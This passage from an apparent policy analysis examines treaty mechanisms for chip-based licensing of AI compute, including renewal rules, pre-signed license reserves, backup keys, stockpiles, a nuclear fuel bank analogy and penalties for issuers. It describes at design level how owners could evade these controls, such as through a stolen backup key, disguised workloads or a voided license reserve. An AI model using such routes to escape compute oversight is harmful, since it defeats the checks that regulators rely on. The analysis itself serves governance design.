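American law addresses a similar problem for ordinary permits. Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, which appears in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers licenses for "an activity of a continuing nature". If the holder makes a "timely and sufficient" renewal application under the agency's rules, the old license "does not expire until the application has been finally determined by the agency", so it remains in force even if the agency delays its decision.

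The application can be weak as long as it is complete. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 76.55 Timely renewal*, which covers certain nuclear certificates, treats an application as sufficient if it addresses every element on a list elsewhere in the rules. The existing certificate then continues even if the agency is likely to refuse renewal eventually.

Section 558(c) helps a licensee when the agency is silent or slow, but it helps much less when the agency openly refuses, because the protection ends once the agency decides. In the Mexican landfill case, it would have kept the site open only for the six days between the permit's expiry and the refusal. A treaty would have to extend the license until an independent panel had ruled on the refusal, since the issuer may be a party to the dispute.

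States would need to change several other things:

- An American license is a legal status, which a statute can prolong by declaring that it continues. A chip needs a signed file, so the treaty has to name somebody who will supply it.
- The agency's own rules determine what counts as timely and sufficient. An issuer could rewrite such rules to catch a particular country, so the treaty should contain the deadline and the list of required documents.
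- A violator would gain by dragging out the review. The extension should have a maximum length, and delays that the operator causes should count against it.
- Under the same section, an agency can withdraw a license that is still running. It normally has to give written notice and a chance to comply first, but not if the holder acted willfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". Nobody can withdraw a chip license, so the extension should come in short pieces, such as four weekly licenses instead of one for a month. The panel could then stop the chips within days if strong evidence appeared. A general exception for the public interest would be far too broad between rivals.

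Even with these changes, an automatic extension would give every violator a reason to ask for a review. The panel could discourage this by rejecting hopeless cases in the first few days.

### Licenses signed in advance

An issuer could sign some licenses ahead of time and leave them with a custodian in a neutral country. The custodian would release them if the panel ordered an extension or the issuer missed a deadline. The issuer couldn't stop the chips by staying silent, because it would have signed the licenses months earlier.

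Britain once proposed a comparable arrangement for nuclear fuel, called a Nuclear Fuel Assurance. Under the draft published by the IAEA, the supplier's government, the buyer's government and the agency would make an agreement to give the buyer more confidence in an existing enrichment contract. A government can still break that promise, whereas an issuer that has handed over signed licenses has already done its part.

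Petrie's 2024 design would let an issuer sign licenses in advance because they carry no date. But a chip rejects any license numbered lower than one it has already used, so an issuer could make the whole reserve worthless by giving one ordinary license a number higher than any in the reserve. The treaty would have to set aside a range of high numbers for the reserve, and operators would have to check each license before loading it. The custodian can verify the signatures with the issuer's public key, but if the manufacturer later put a different key in the firmware, the old licenses would fail on any chip that installed the update.

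The main version of the 2025 design uses random numbers, so an issuer can't sign licenses in advance. Petrie also describes security blocks that use a counter instead, and an issuer could predict the counter's next values and sign for them. But he recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip so that one flaw can't defeat them all, and any kind that used random numbers would still halt its part of the chip. Designers would have to give up some of that protection to make a reserve of pre-signed licenses possible.

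A custodian might also release licenses to a violator because of a bribe or an order from its own government, or refuse to release them to an innocent operator. If the issuer encrypted the files and gave the panel the password, neither the custodian nor the panel could release them alone, but either could block a release. A custodian with 60 days of licenses can keep the chips running for only 60 days, which limits the possible damage. The reserve would also have to stay closed during a general emergency pause, because operators would otherwise draw on it just when researchers had found a reason to stop.

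### A backup keyholder or a private stockpile

A backup keyholder could sign new licenses if the issuer refused. Each chip would hold a second public key and accept a signature from either party. This would work even if each license had to include a random number generated by the chip, and the supply of licenses would never run out.

A backup key would also be more dangerous, because the chip can't tell whether a panel ordered the license. A dishonest backup keyholder, or a thief with its key, could run a secret data center for years. Engineers might limit the harm by having chips accept backup licenses for no more than 30 days of computing each, and no more than two in a row. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would expose only part of the stock. Backup copies of the issuer's own key protect against fire and sabotage, but they don't help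 if the issuer controls them all and refuses to sign.

Operators could instead hold a reserve of licenses themselves. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licenses only after the chips provide signed evidence that they have used their old ones. A treaty could allow a fixed reserve, say two 30-day licenses per chip, and use the same evidence to enforce the limit. Operators could then keep their chips running during a dispute, without relying on anyone else, while the reserve lasted.

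Nobody could take the stockpile away from a violator either. With two spare licenses and an average of 15 days left on the current one, its chips would keep working for about 75 days after it was found in violation, which is again long enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A custodian could have withheld the spare licenses, but only by using the kind of discretion the stockpile was meant to avoid.

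### Computing that needs no license

A baseline allowance is a limited set of computations that a chip may always perform, even after its license expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights and describe two forms. In the first, a chip might run anything if it could confirm that it belonged to a small cluster with little network bandwidth. In the second, certain authorities might permanently approve particular workloads, such as running a model they had found to be safe.

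Aarne and Petrie think that if the baseline allowance covered most uses other than research and development, states might not need a separate way to extend expired rules. States might also accept majority voting more readily, since a state that lost a vote could fall back on the allowance.

They warn, however, that it would be "technically very challenging" in early versions of flexHEG, and say it could perhaps come later. A simpler allowance based on speed shows why. If unlicensed chips could run at 5% of normal speed, 20,000 H100s would do the work of 1,000 at full speed. That would be useful to a hospital, but it would also be enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the MIRI draft's limit, in about 12 days. To tell these uses apart, the chip has to detect what it is computing or how many other chips are sharing the work, and an owner with a prohibited project will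 try to disguise both.

Permanent approval has another cost. If an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could stop chips from running it.

Even a perfect baseline would not protect a company in the middle of a large training run, which is what licenses exist to control. The issuer could still hold back a rival's AI program, but could no longer threaten the rival's hospitals to do it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to refuse to be locked out of frontier research indefinitely.

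### The uranium bank

Governments have already created a backup supplier for nuclear fuel. A country that buys its fuel abroad could lose its supply in a political dispute and might then build its own enrichment plant, which could also produce material for bombs. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, offered $50 million towards an international reserve if governments contributed another $100 million, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010). The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the plan in December 2010. Twenty-eight members voted for it, six abstained and none voted against (Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*).

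The bank began operating in Kazakhstan in late 2019. It holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA says could make enough fuel to power a large city for three years. The bank is a last resort, and the IAEA lists five conditions for using it:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The country can't obtain uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
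- The IAEA's latest report on the country found no diversion of declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's board is not considering any issue about safeguards (inspections and accounting for nuclear material) in that country.
- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will also cover the uranium it receives.

The country must also pay the full cost of restocking the bank. The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions, and keeps the board informed. Russia's separate reserve works in a similar way. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* explains that the board doesn't have to authorize each agreement, so a supplier that has cut off a country's fuel can't simply vote against the release.

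The Director General still has to make judgments, starting with what counts as exceptional circumstances. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, raised this problem with an early draft. He doubted that the Director General could assess why a supply had stopped, because the agency doesn't know the terms of fuel contracts. Those contracts usually leave such questions to three arbitrators, who can take months or years. He also asked how the Director General would confirm that a country had failed to find uranium elsewhere.

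Goldschmidt also thought the draft was too lenient, because a country could pass the test on declared material while inspectors still had unanswered questions about undeclared material. The final conditions are stricter because they require a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but applying them still takes judgment.

The condition about issues before the board also gives governments some influence over releases. A supplier with a seat on the board could cut off a country's fuel and then raise a safeguards complaint against it. As the condition is worded, the country would not qualify while the board considered the complaint. John Ritch, a former American ambassador to the IAEA who led the World Nuclear Association at the time, raised a broader doubt in 2010, saying that nobody had explained how governments would deny fuel to a country that was meeting its commitments and then supply it through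 the IAEA.

The bank's operator said that no country had asked for the uranium by August 2024 (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, 2024). The ordinary market may have worked well enough, or the bank may have discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off. Either way, no Director General is known to have released uranium over a powerful supplier's objection, so the bank is a useful model for the rules but little evidence that they would hold under pressure.

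A license reserve would be much faster than the uranium bank. The first uranium shipment took more than four weeks to reach the bank by truck, ship and train, according to the IAEA, while a license file takes seconds to send. The custodian's conditions could also be easier to check, because a clerk could use dated records to confirm whether the operator had applied on time, whether a license had arrived, and whether the panel had made a finding. The panel would make the hard judgment of whether there had been a breach.

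### Penalties for the issuer

A backup keeps the chips running but doesn't penalize the issuer for refusing, so the issuer might as well try. Making the issuer pay compensation would discourage this only if the sum were large. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 20,000 of them cost about $625 million. If they last five years, each idle month wastes about $10 million of that price. A government that wanted to delay a rival's AI program might consider $10 million a month cheap.

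The operator's lost contracts and training time would be worth more but harder to prove. A treaty could set a fixed sum for each day a chip is idle, and require issuers to deposit money in advance so that they couldn't refuse to pay. But if the sum were very high, an honest issuer would hesitate to act even when 600 chips had disappeared.

The other parties could also take away the issuer's right to sign. This helps the operator only if its chips already accept somebody else's key. If a license needs four of five signatures, expelling one keyholder means all four others have to sign, unless they can also lower the threshold. If the key is built into the circuit, as in Petrie's 2025 design, an expelled issuer would lose its legal right to sign, but its signatures would still work on existing chips, including those owned by a violator.

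Matching suspension is a faster penalty. If one state withheld licenses for 2,000 chips without a finding, the other could withhold licenses for 2,000 of the first state's chips in return. No tribunal has to act first, but each side must be able to stop the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie's mutual veto would make that possible. Matching suspension would not protect a smaller state that has no key.

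Matching can also punish the wrong side. If the original refusal was a response to hidden chips, the state that hid them would be retaliating against a state that was enforcing the treaty. Matching the number of chips may still cause unequal harm, since 2,000 chips could be a small part of one country's stock and nearly all of another's. The threat of matching would also do little to deter a state that has secretly learned to run its chips without licenses. A treaty could reduce these risks by allowing matching only after the panel had missed its deadline and requiring it to stop once the panel ruled.

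### If the reviewers can't rule

Governments can prevent a panel from ruling. By blocking appointments, the United States has kept the WTO's Appellate Body from hearing appeals since December 2019. In 2020 the European Union, China and some other WTO members agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. The United States didn't join, so the arrangement doesn't cover disputes with the government that blocked the appointments. States that want a substitute for a licensing panel should agree on it in the original treaty, before any of them has a case it could lose.

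If the chips stop running while the panel's ruling is pending, the issuer gains from having no ruling and so has a reason to block the panel. If a provisional extension keeps them running, a violator and its allies have that reason instead. A fixed limit on the extension doesn't solve this, because the issuer could block the panel until the extension expired.

The treaty could instead penalize whichever side obstructed the process. Each side might have five days to name one panelist, with an outside official choosing the third. If the issuer's side named nobody, the custodian would keep releasing short licenses until that side named someone. If the operator's side named nobody, the releases would stop. The custodian could apply this rule by checking the date. A government might still name a panelist who never turned up, so the rule would have to treat an absence as a failure to name anyone.
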